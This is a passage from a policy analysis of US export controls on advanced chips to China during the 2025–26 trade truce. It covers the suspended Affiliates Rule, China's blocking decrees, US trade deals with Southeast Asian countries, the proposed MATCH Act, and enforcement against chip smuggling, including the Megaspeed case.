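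In December 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former officials, that the administration had dropped a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over a hacking campaign and would not issue major new export controls on China. Reuters reported in February 2026 that Washington had put several other measures on hold before a Trump–Xi summit, including a ban on China Telecom's operations in the United States and limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres. These measures were mostly restrictions on Chinese business in America, not export controls, so the decision to pause them suggests a general policy of avoiding conflict with China.

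BIS's public conduct for most of the year fits the reports. Its guidance of 31 May on the headquarters test, for instance, clarified an existing requirement without adding a new one. But staff losses could also explain BIS's inactivity, as well as the gap in new listings in 2025. Neither government has confirmed such a bargain, and the reports may describe an American decision to hold back, without any formal agreement by Beijing to do anything in return.

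If there was a bargain, its terms were loose on the Chinese side as well. US officials complained that rare earths were arriving late. China had kept its April 2025 licence requirement for seven of these metals, so its officials could delay a shipment by processing the paperwork slowly, without breaking any published promise. American officials could respond by delaying chip licences. Because any such bargain was unwritten, neither side could easily prove that the other was cheating.

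On 15 November 2026, less than a week after publishing the notice that extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips in third countries. This was the clearest evidence that the truce did not completely freeze export controls. Washington was evidently willing to keep one control suspended for Beijing while imposing another that affected Chinese companies, at least once its concern about evasion had grown strong enough.

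### What the courts did to the tariff threat

The Busan exchange had covered both export controls and tariffs, and in February 2026 Washington lost much of its tariff leverage. The Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on national emergencies, does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Trump had used that law for the tariff over fentanyl and for the general tariff on Chinese goods, including the 24 percentage points he had suspended under the truce.

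After the ruling, Washington could no longer offer part of its side of the bargain. China had made concessions partly in return for the suspension of a tariff that the president had no power to impose under that law. Trump could turn to other statutes, but they are slower or narrower. One allows a general tariff of up to 15 percent for 150 days unless Congress extends it. Others require an investigation first, as the tariff on re-exported chips did. None of them offered an easy replacement for the sudden 100 percent tariff that Trump had threatened in October 2025.

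The ruling did not affect export controls, which BIS could still change immediately. A negotiator who can no longer threaten sudden, very high tariffs has more reason to rely on the threats that remain, so the ruling probably made the suspended Affiliates Rule more valuable to Washington as leverage and harder to give up permanently. This is an inference from the law, and no official has described the negotiations in these terms.

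### China's regulations against foreign jurisdiction

Beijing strengthened its legal position during the truce. On 7 April 2026 the State Council adopted Decree 835, on countering what it calls unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction, and a companion decree on supply chains, Decree 834. Both took effect immediately. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) describes them.

Decree 835 is a blocking law, like the British order of 1982 that told companies to ignore the pipeline embargo. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) gives its definition of the target as foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations. The procedure works roughly as follows:

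1. The Ministry of Justice, working with other departments, examines a foreign measure. It considers whether the measure complies with international law, how closely the conduct is connected to the foreign state, and how much harm China suffers.
2. If the ministry finds the measure improper, it can forbid people and companies to carry it out or help to do so.
3. The government can put foreign companies or individuals that promote or help to implement the measure on a "malicious entity list". Penalties include frozen assets, fines and a ban on receiving data from China.
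4. Chinese citizens and companies that suffer losses can sue those who enforced the measure, with official support.

China had already adopted blocking rules and a law against foreign sanctions in 2021. Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) explains that the new decrees add an investigating ministry, an interagency procedure and criminal liability, but leave key terms undefined. In Article 4 of Decree 835, China also claims the right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China. China therefore objects to American extraterritorial rules in a decree that also gives a legal basis for its own, such as the suspended licence requirement for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths.

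The companion decree could make the Affiliates Rule harder to obey. A seller needs to find out who owns its Chinese customer, usually through questionnaires, audits and visits. Article 13 of Decree 834 subjects the collection of supply-chain information in China to closer scrutiny. According to the Mondaq note, it does not prohibit normal checks, but it raises the risk for companies whose checks break China's existing data or security laws. Another article lets officials investigate foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese companies, which could include a company that ends a contract because of foreign sanctions.

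Suppose a German manufacturer sells American-made valves to a chip plant in Wuxi, and a company on the Entity List owns 60 percent of the plant. If the Affiliates Rule returned, continuing to sell without a US licence would break US law. But if the Ministry of Justice had declared the rule improper, stopping could put the manufacturer on the malicious entity list, and the plant could sue it in a Chinese court. The manufacturer's safest choice might be to close its Chinese business, which neither government is likely to want.

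That conflict has not arisen, because the Affiliates Rule has been on hold for as long as the decree has existed. The ministry has instead used Decree 835 against the European Union. In May 2026 it declared that an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, was unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). In August the ministry reached the same conclusion about an investigation of the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy.

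The JD.com order shows how the decree works in practice. The European Commission was examining whether foreign subsidies had helped the company, and had asked Chinese organisations for information held in China. On 19 August the ministry barred everyone from carrying out or assisting with these measures, with immediate effect, according to the Chinese state media article *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (Global Times, 2026). A Chinese bank that received such a request then had a legal reason to refuse and faced a legal risk if it complied. The Commission can still decide the case on the evidence it already has.

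When Xinhua reviewed the decree's use in September, it mentioned only these two European cases. Chinese officials may have avoided a case against the United States to preserve the truce. They may also have found European requests for documents an easier first target than BIS's chip controls, which foreign companies obey because they depend on American suppliers. A Chinese order does not reduce that dependence, so Decree 835 should work best on companies that would lose more in China than in America.

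### Six weeks of doubt about the Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule was due to take effect again on 10 November 2026. In the week of the September summit, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced that the two governments had extended their truce to 10 January 2027, which left time for Trump and Xi to meet again in Shenzhen in November, as planned. Bessent did not say whether the extension covered the rule, and only BIS could change the date in the regulations.

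Lawyers disagreed about whether the announcement meant that BIS would extend the suspension. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) told clients that BIS would extend it "accordingly". The National Law Review (2026) noted that the government had not explicitly confirmed an extension. On 28 October, with less than two weeks of the suspension left, Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) warned that the rule was still scheduled to return.

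BIS filed its notice on the afternoon of 5 November, about six weeks after Bessent's announcement and five days before the rule would have taken effect again. The Federal Register published the notice on 9 November. BIS gave no reason for the extension and did not mention China. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) concluded that export controls remained closely tied to trade policy.

The notice does not name the day on which the Affiliates Rule returns. Its summary extends the suspension "through January 10, 2027", while the line that gives the legal dates uses "until". National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) and Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) both give 10 January. In the notice of the first suspension, however, BIS also wrote "until November 9, 2026" and set the return for 10 November. On the same pattern, the rule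 returns on Monday, 11 January 2027, unless BIS extends the suspension again. A cautious exporter would avoid relying on the extra day.

Law firms also disagreed about what exporters must do during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stated that sellers must still investigate owners under Red Flag 29. This seems to conflict with the first notice, in which BIS suspended all the changes the Affiliates Rule had made, including Red Flag 29. Exporters must still respond to other signs of diversion, as they had to before the rule.

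### What companies did to prepare

The suspension was a natural test of the prediction that companies prepare less for a control once governments have bargained over it, but the evidence so far is thin. No survey shows how many exporters spent the year tracing ownership, and lawyers' advice is a poor guide to what their clients did.

The advice was consistent. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) told exporters to collect ownership information, budget for screening software and rewrite their contracts and end-user certificates. It also advised them to decide which doubtful customers were worth a licence application and to plan how to wind down sales to the others. It added that BIS might postpone the rule again. The National Law Review recommended new customer questionnaires and training for sales and logistics staff.

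Some of these notes suggest that many companies had put off preparing. In October Dechert addressed "companies that paused or deprioritized" their preparations, and the Mondaq note on the truce addressed those that had not used the year to build a compliance programme. Law firms sell compliance help, so they gain from making delay sound common and dangerous. But they talk to exporters every day and would have little reason to write this way if most clients were ready.

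Waiting for BIS to announce its decision was not workable. A manufacturer that needed eight weeks to find out who owned its customers, for example, would have had to start by 15 September, before anyone had announced a longer truce, to be ready for 10 November. If it had waited for the notice of 5 November and BIS had let the rule return, it would have had five days. To be ready for 11 January, it would have to start by 16 November.

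As with the Huawei reprieves, the companies that did nothing saved money, at least for two more months. The advantage of a short extension over a long one is that the next deadline is always too close for a careful company to forget. But it also means that companies have to keep paying for preparations they may never use.

### Should security controls be negotiable?

The H200 decision revived an argument that Reagan's advisers had over the Soviet pipeline. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision by arguing that export controls should change with technology, and said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, the chip had become old enough to sell. The H200 was a generation behind, but Chinese companies could not yet make anything as good. Its age also does not explain why the policy changed soon after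 a trade truce, or why the US government wanted a quarter of the chips' value.

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He argues that a lack of computing power is the main thing holding Chinese developers back, and that advanced AI will matter enormously for military power. Anthropic competes with those developers, so he also has a commercial interest in the controls. The comparison is much too strong for a single chip, which has many harmless uses, but it makes more sense for hundreds of thousands of chips, the scale of the stock in Hong Kong.

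The events of 2026 count against Lutnick's earlier argument that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing accepted that technology where it was hardest to replace and protected its own industry elsewhere. This rationing also left the critics' fears untested, because 600,000 chips were sitting in a warehouse and not being used to train models.

Some members of Congress wanted to keep chip controls out of trade negotiations. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales. His committee approved the bill in January 2026 despite opposition from Sacks. Such a law would make the controls more credible to foundries and data centre operators, because a president could not trade them away at a summit. It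 would also leave the president with less to offer in a crisis such as the magnet shortage of 2025.

The best defence of bargaining is that rare earth supplies are also a security interest, and a government that refuses on principle to trade one security interest for another may end up less secure overall. But the January 2026 tariff strengthens John Moolenaar's earlier warning about revenue from chip sales, because it turned an informal expectation of 15 percent into regular income at 25 percent.

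Both sides could accept a bargain in which officials assessed a control's value before deciding whether the minerals were worth more. When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, it promised to keep evaluating the security interests involved in listed companies' unlisted affiliates. A year later, it could reasonably have repealed the rule if the risk was small, restored it if the risk was serious, or explained why the minerals justified a further delay. It extended the suspension to the day the truce was due to end and published no findings.

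## Trade deals that bind third countries to US controls

Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for concessions from China. It has also offered lower tariffs or AI chips to governments that help with its controls. Malaysia, for example, gains little from keeping American technology away from Chinese companies and may lose business, so a lower tariff can serve as the compensation that linkage theory describes.

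### The clauses for Malaysia and Cambodia

President Trump signed trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Article 5.2 of each agreement covers export controls, but Malaysia's obligation is broader. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". The *Cambodia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) requires Cambodia to align only with relevant controls, case by case, when Washington asks. Both governments must also stop their companies from "backfilling", which means supplying buyers whom US controls have cut off from other sellers.

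| Subject | Malaysia | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Align with all unilateral controls in force | Align with relevant controls case by case, on request |
| Entity List | Cooperate towards restricting its nationals' dealings with listed parties, consistent with domestic law | Cooperate towards restricting its nationals' dealings with listed parties from third countries |
| Foreign investment | Explore a way to screen it for security risks | Share available information about it on request |
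| Notice to leave | 180 days | Six months |

Neither agreement mentions AI chips in its main text. The articles on transshipment concern goods that evade US tariffs, so the general promise to align with US controls would cover a Malaysian trader who forwarded chips to China. Malaysia had already begun requiring permits under its own law in July 2025 for exports and transshipments of American AI chips.

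The words "in force" leave unclear whether Malaysia must follow the US controls of October 2025 or whatever controls the United States has at the time. The Affiliates Rule was in force on the day Trump signed, but BIS suspended it 15 days later. If the agreement had already applied, Malaysia might have been drafting an ownership test just as Washington stopped using its own. If Malaysia must follow current controls, its obligations will change whenever Washington changes those controls in a deal with Beijing.

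Malaysia's critics focused on Article 5.1, which deals with matching US import restrictions. Azmin Ali, a former trade minister, called it the "most damaging clause" and argued that it would force Malaysia to side with Washington, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. Zafrul Aziz, the minister who had negotiated the deal, replied that Malaysia would act only on concerns that both countries shared. The wording of Article 5.1 partly supports him, since it refers to "a shared economic or national security concern". The export control clause has no such condition, so his defence is weaker there.

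The United States promised little in return on export controls. It "may" consider a partner's cooperation when it administers them, but it does not have to. Neither agreement creates a tribunal. A government that thinks the other has breached the agreement can review the terms and act under its own law. The United States could impose a tariff or refuse a licence, while Malaysia has no comparable way to put pressure on the United States.

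### Whether the agreements are in force

According to Malay Mail's *Malaysia-US trade pact to take effect only after exchange of ratification notices* (2026), Malaysia's agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm in writing that they have completed their domestic procedures, unless they choose another date. They had not done so by February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the deal was supposed to reduce. According to Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*, the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void" on 16 March but later appeared to retreat. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) noted that neither side had sent a formal notice of termination. An economist cited in VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* said in late November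 that the agreement was still unratified.

Both governments still cite the agreement in their arguments. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods, under a law that allows tariffs against unfair trade practices. The office would consider 25 percent if it found Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *US proposes tariffs of up to 18pct on Malaysian goods*. Johari replied that the United States had promised a total of at most 19 percent, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*.

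Malaysia therefore has no legal duty to copy US controls, but it has a reason to look cooperative until Washington sets the final rate in early 2027. It is hard to judge how strong that reason is, since the findings against Malaysia concerned industrial plans, state financing, foreign overproduction and labour protection, not export controls.

USTR's *The United States and Cambodia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* called the Cambodian deal "a legally binding agreement". It takes effect when the second government gives notice that its procedures are complete, and it is unclear whether both had given notice by late November 2026. Even so, the State Department ended its arms embargo on Cambodia in November 2025, and BIS removed the country from Country Group D:5 in February 2026. Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security issues final rule removing Cambodia* links both steps to the trade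 deal's announcement.

Because of that change, a company headquartered in Cambodia no longer falls under the headquarters test for advanced chips. Shipments of those chips to Cambodia itself still need a licence, because the country remains in another restricted group. The US conceded little, since Cambodia buys few AI chips, but the change shows that it will adjust its country lists for a government that signs a trade deal.

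### The Gulf chip deals and the European statement

The Gulf states mainly wanted chips. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. The White House said the Emirates would bring their security regulations closer to US rules and protect American technology from diversion.

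Neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia could buy such chips without US licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42's limit was about a third of its reported annual share.

These conditions bind the companies through the licences, whether or not the governments' promises have legal force. Since the chips are sold in instalments, Washington can also enforce the bargain by refusing the next licence if chips go missing. That threat weakens as the data centres fill up, because the United States cannot easily take back chips already delivered. The Emirates also has leverage from its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, since refusing a licence would put at risk investment that the administration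 had advertised.

The European Union and the United States set out a similar exchange, in much vaguer terms, in their joint statement of 21 August 2025. The EU intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It also planned to work with Washington on technology security requirements in line with US ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would then try to make the chip exports easier. The statement is a political declaration, so it has no date of entry into force and neither side can sue over it.

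The European Commission also lacks the power to deliver much of what Washington wants. EU law sets common rules for dual-use exports, but national governments issue the licences, as the Dutch government does for ASML.

### Korean and Taiwanese plants in China

Washington has also pressured partners by withdrawing a permission their companies already had. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make memory chips in China, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. After the October 2022 controls, BIS gave these plants temporary permissions and later made them "validated end users". This status had no expiry date and let suppliers ship approved American equipment to the plants without a separate licence for each sale.

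On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this status for the Korean companies' plants on 31 December. TSMC disclosed that its Nanjing plant would also lose the status on 31 December. BIS described the permissions as a loophole that gave foreign-owned plants a privilege no American-owned plant had. It said it would grant licences for what the plants needed to keep running, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology. It expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year, roughly four times the number it estimated for the whole Affiliates Rule.

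Shortly before the deadline, Reuters reported that Washington had approved annual licences for Samsung and SK Hynix covering 2026. TSMC announced a similar licence on 1 January. The plants kept operating, but their suppliers' standing permission became one that the US government has to renew each year.

The timing suggests a connection with trade talks, but no published deal term confirms one. BIS acted four days after Trump met President Lee Jae-myung in Washington, while the two governments were still arguing over the details of South Korea's promised investment. The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026) describes the eventual deal as a cut in the US tariff from 25 to 15 percent in return for a $350 billion investment package. Taiwan also obtained a 15 percent rate, and special treatment for its chips, in agreements signed in 2026, after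 TSMC had received its licence. The desire to treat American and foreign plants alike is enough to explain the revocation. Even so, the South Korean and Taiwanese governments now have to consider their companies' licence renewals whenever they negotiate with Washington.

### A deadline for allied toolmakers

Some members of Congress want to replace this kind of discretion with a timetable. Sponsors from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both chambers on 2 April 2026, but it had not become law by late November. The bill would give countries that make essential chipmaking tools, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, a fixed period to match US restrictions on China. If they did not, BIS would have to impose US controls on their companies' products. It would do so through the foreign direct product rule, according to a lead sponsor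 (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

The Senate version of the bill allows 150 days for diplomacy and a conditional extension of up to 90 days, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, offered the House version in April. It allows 240 days and one extension of up to 60 days. If Congress passed the bill in mid-December 2026, the first deadline would fall in mid-May 2027 under the Senate version and mid-August 2027 under the House version.

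Baumgartner's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), works in these steps:

1. Within 90 days, US agencies identify "chokepoint" tools that China cannot make in comparable quality and volume, and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips.
2. US diplomats ask allies to control the tools for all of China. They also ask them to presume refusal for any covered item going to the listed plants, and to require licences for servicing machines there.
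3. At the deadline, the agencies either certify that every supplier country has done so or name those that have not.
4. BIS imposes equivalent US controls on exports from the named countries. It can do this by removing their existing exemptions or by claiming jurisdiction over any tool with more than zero controlled US content.

BIS would also have to write to the heads of the toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties. The law would expire after five years.

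The text's threats are more binding than its assurances. If a country aligns after the deadline, the agencies "may" lift the US controls, but they "shall" reimpose them within 60 days if the country later weakens its own rules or starts granting licences too freely. Allies therefore have a good reason to comply before the deadline, which keeps them off the list, because those that comply later have no guarantee that the controls will be lifted.

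The sponsors base their case on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older technology than the extreme ultraviolet machines that ASML has never shipped to China. Chinese engineers can print advanced chips with DUV machines by exposing each wafer several times. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that Huawei's Ascend AI chips depend on them. More than 300 of the machines are thought to be running. Unlike a sales ban, ending servicing would affect machines already in China.

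The Dutch government has campaigned openly against the bill. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill from passing. A spokeswoman for Ricketts said the same day that she expected it to be included in the annual defence bill.

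The Dutch have a commercial interest here, since ASML expects about 20 percent of its sales to come from China in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). He also argued that the bill would speed up China's own toolmaking. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replied that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build that industry in any case.

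Both are probably right about the direction of Chinese policy, so the disagreement is about timing. IO+ reports that output from unserviced machines would start to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, and that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. If those figures are right, a ban on new sales would have little effect at first, while a ban on servicing could hurt Chinese chipmakers well before China had replacement machines. Critics respond that Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and learn to maintain and copy them.

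Two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands and Bernd Lange of Germany, warned that selective enforcement could damage trust in American leadership on technology. The US government was asking ASML to give up Chinese customers while letting Nvidia sell them H200 chips in return for a quarter of the proceeds. An American official could reply that selling China finished chips is safer than helping it make its own.

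### Agreed alignment and imposed reach

A partner country that adopts its own export controls enforces them with its own customs officers and courts. Malaysian officers, for example, can seize a crate of servers at a Malaysian port, which BIS cannot do. This helps most against small trading companies, which have little to fear from the Entity List. But the partner also decides how strictly to enforce the controls. Controls that the US imposes itself avoid this problem for a company that depends on American parts as much as ASML does, because BIS can threaten it directly.

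Agreed and imposed controls also differ in what a partner government can undo. Malaysia can decline to ratify its agreement before it takes effect, and could leave it afterwards with 180 days' notice. The Dutch government can loosen its own licensing at any time, though the MATCH Act would then restore US controls. South Korea can't change the rules for American equipment in its companies' Chinese plants, because the United States grants the permission. A government under imposed controls can still refuse to help enforce them, for example by not sharing customs records, or it can pass a blocking law.

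China can retaliate whether a government agrees to align with US controls or the US imposes them, but the targets differ. A government that signs an agreement exposes itself. In November 2025, China's Commerce Ministry expressed "grave concerns" about the Malaysian agreement before it had any legal effect. If the US imposes the controls, the government can more easily tell Beijing that it objected, as Berendsen did. But if ASML stopped servicing a Chinese plant because US law required it, Beijing could still use Decree 835 against the company, even though the Dutch government had opposed the law.

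## Enforcement and diversion of AI chips during the truce

An export control that Washington has bargained over can weaken while remaining in the regulations if officials stop enforcing it. During 2025 and 2026, BIS went more than a year without adding any names to the Entity List, but over the same period it collected large fines and the Justice Department charged more chip smugglers.

Counts of seizures and arrests do not measure how much smuggling occurs. If smugglers send 100 shipments a year and officials catch 10 percent of them, officials seize 10. They would also seize 10 if smugglers sent 50 and officials caught 20 percent. A rise in arrests can likewise mean better enforcement or more smuggling.

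### Additions to the Entity List

BIS added names to the list at least four times in the second half of 2024, in July, October, November and December. The October rule added 26 entries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024). BIS kept adding names through the first months of the tariff talks, with a gap in the summer of 2025, and then stopped.

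| Date | Additions to the Entity List | Of these, in China |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 80 | More than 50 |
| September 2025 | 32 | 23 |
| October 2025 | 29 | 19 |
| From then until 22 November 2026 | None | None |
| 23 November 2026 | 7 | None |

The September total comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). The October figures, from its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), include three addresses as well as named parties. Those additions took effect on 8 October, the day before China's rare-earth announcements. Since the Busan meeting three weeks later, BIS has not added any company in China to the list.

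*US Removes Chinese Firm from Export Blacklist for Smoother Trade*, PRIA's summary of the rule, reports that the US removed a Chinese company and six of its aliases from its export blacklist on 10 November 2025, the day BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule.

Washington added few new names, although it had many candidates. Reuters reported in June 2026 that it had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. They included the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

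That report is fairly strong evidence that the truce reduced listings, but a freeze that applied only to China would not explain why BIS made no listings anywhere for 13 months. BIS could still have listed companies in other countries, as it did in October 2025, when nine of the entries in the table were in Turkey and one was in the United Arab Emirates. Either officials stopped using the list altogether, perhaps because so many cases involve a Chinese supplier, or something besides the truce was also slowing BIS down.

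### Fines and prosecutions

On 28 July 2025, the day US and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm, the Justice Department announced that Cadence had agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling chip design software to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest foundry, without the necessary licences.

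Both cases concerned old conduct. Cadence's sales to the university had ended by 2021, and Applied Materials' shipments dated from the first years after SMIC was added to the Entity List in 2020. The fines therefore show that officials were willing to finish investigations during the talks, but they are weak evidence of how closely BIS was watching shipments in 2026.

Fining an American exporter is also easier to reconcile with a truce than listing a Chinese buyer. A fine punishes a US company for a past sale and takes nothing more from the buyer, whereas a listing publicly names the buyer and cuts it off from future supplies. Officials who wanted to look strict without provoking Beijing would therefore choose fines.

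In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office. Prosecutors alleged the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. The departments also claimed that export control penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but gave no figures.

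The second claim is hard to believe as a comparison of totals. In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. Eighteen times that penalty alone would be $5.4 billion, but the Cadence and Applied Materials penalties total about $392 million. The departments may have compared a good year with a bad one, or used average penalties. The count of defendants is more useful, although it too lacks a baseline. There was little reason to smuggle AI chips on a large scale before the October 2022 controls, so prosecutors would probably have brought more cases by 2026 under any administration.

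### Staff and money

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. For 2026 the administration asked for more than $300 million, and Congress provided about $235 million. The size of the request suggests that the administration had not decided to let the controls lapse, but hiring and training investigators takes time. In the meantime, the staff departures and licence backlog of summer 2025 left BIS with less experience.

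BIS has few staff in the places where AI chips are most likely to be diverted. As recently as 2024, it had one export control officer to check on buyers across Southeast Asia. An officer can visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on its servers with the seller's records. This confirms only where the servers are that day, so BIS has to return to find out whether they have moved.

### Estimates of smuggled and rented computing power

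The usual baseline for chip smuggling before the truce is a 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist inferred the total from reported cases and other indirect evidence, since nobody has a record of the shipments.

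The middle estimate of smuggled chips equals 70 percent of the maximum number of Ascend chips that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, expected Huawei to make in 2025. But the top of the range is more than twenty times the bottom, so a second study with equally wide margins would not show whether smuggling had doubled or halved during the truce.

In a later forecast, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, expected Chinese companies to get nearly a third of their advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), a Bloomberg report, gives a single figure for each, with no range or method. The forecast predates the November 2026 rule on remote access. It also gives shares of computing power, not numbers of chips,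 so it cannot show whether smuggling has risen or fallen since 2024.

The Institute forecast that, of every 100 units of advanced computing power available to Chinese companies, about 33 would come from rental and 7 from smuggling. Renting was generally lawful at the time, so perfect enforcement of the existing rules would have removed the 7 smuggled units but left most of the 33 rented ones.

Chip prices are another possible measure of enforcement. The sharp rise in H200 prices in mainland China could have been caused by stricter US enforcement, growing demand or Beijing's own limits on imports. Prices for Blackwell servers would be a better guide because Washington never allowed the servers to be sold to China, but only if compared month by month with prices in a country where the chips are legal.

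### Megaspeed and the delayed listing

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. US officials suspected that some of them had reached China. Several departments wanted to list the company during the truce, but BIS did not do so for months.

By the Justice Department's account, Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore that month and interviewed its then chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. By late November 2026 neither department had announced charges against Megaspeed, and no authority had publicly established that it diverted chips.

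Megaspeed denies doing so. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia had found "no evidence of any violations", according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. Malaysia's trade ministry contradicted part of this in November 2026, saying that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, and that its visits to their data centres were routine. The ministry was working with customs officers to find out whether chips had been re-exported, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

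Nvidia partly supports Megaspeed's account. According to Observer, Nvidia said it had looked into earlier claims of diversion and found no evidence, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg in October that the company had counted every one of its processors at Megaspeed. Nvidia had an interest in that result because it sold the chips. Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to make an inventory.

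Singapore's police and customs had begun their own investigation in February 2025 into whether Megaspeed and other companies made false declarations when they bought servers. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. In February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continued (Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026)).

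The ministry also complained about Washington's response. Singapore's police needed information from Supermicro, the American company that supplied the servers, and first asked US officials in July 2025 to help secure the company's cooperation. After several more requests, they had still received little information. This is only Singapore's account, but the result is odd given that the US government wanted to trace the chips. The trade talks do not easily explain it either, because the US could have answered Singapore's police request without publicly moving against China.

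Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors rely on ordinary fraud law. By July 2026 they had charged four people and four companies with offences that included deceiving suppliers of servers. They charged a fifth person and two more companies in November, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). These charges require proof that someone lied, but they do not depend on the state of US-China relations.

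### Who held up the listing

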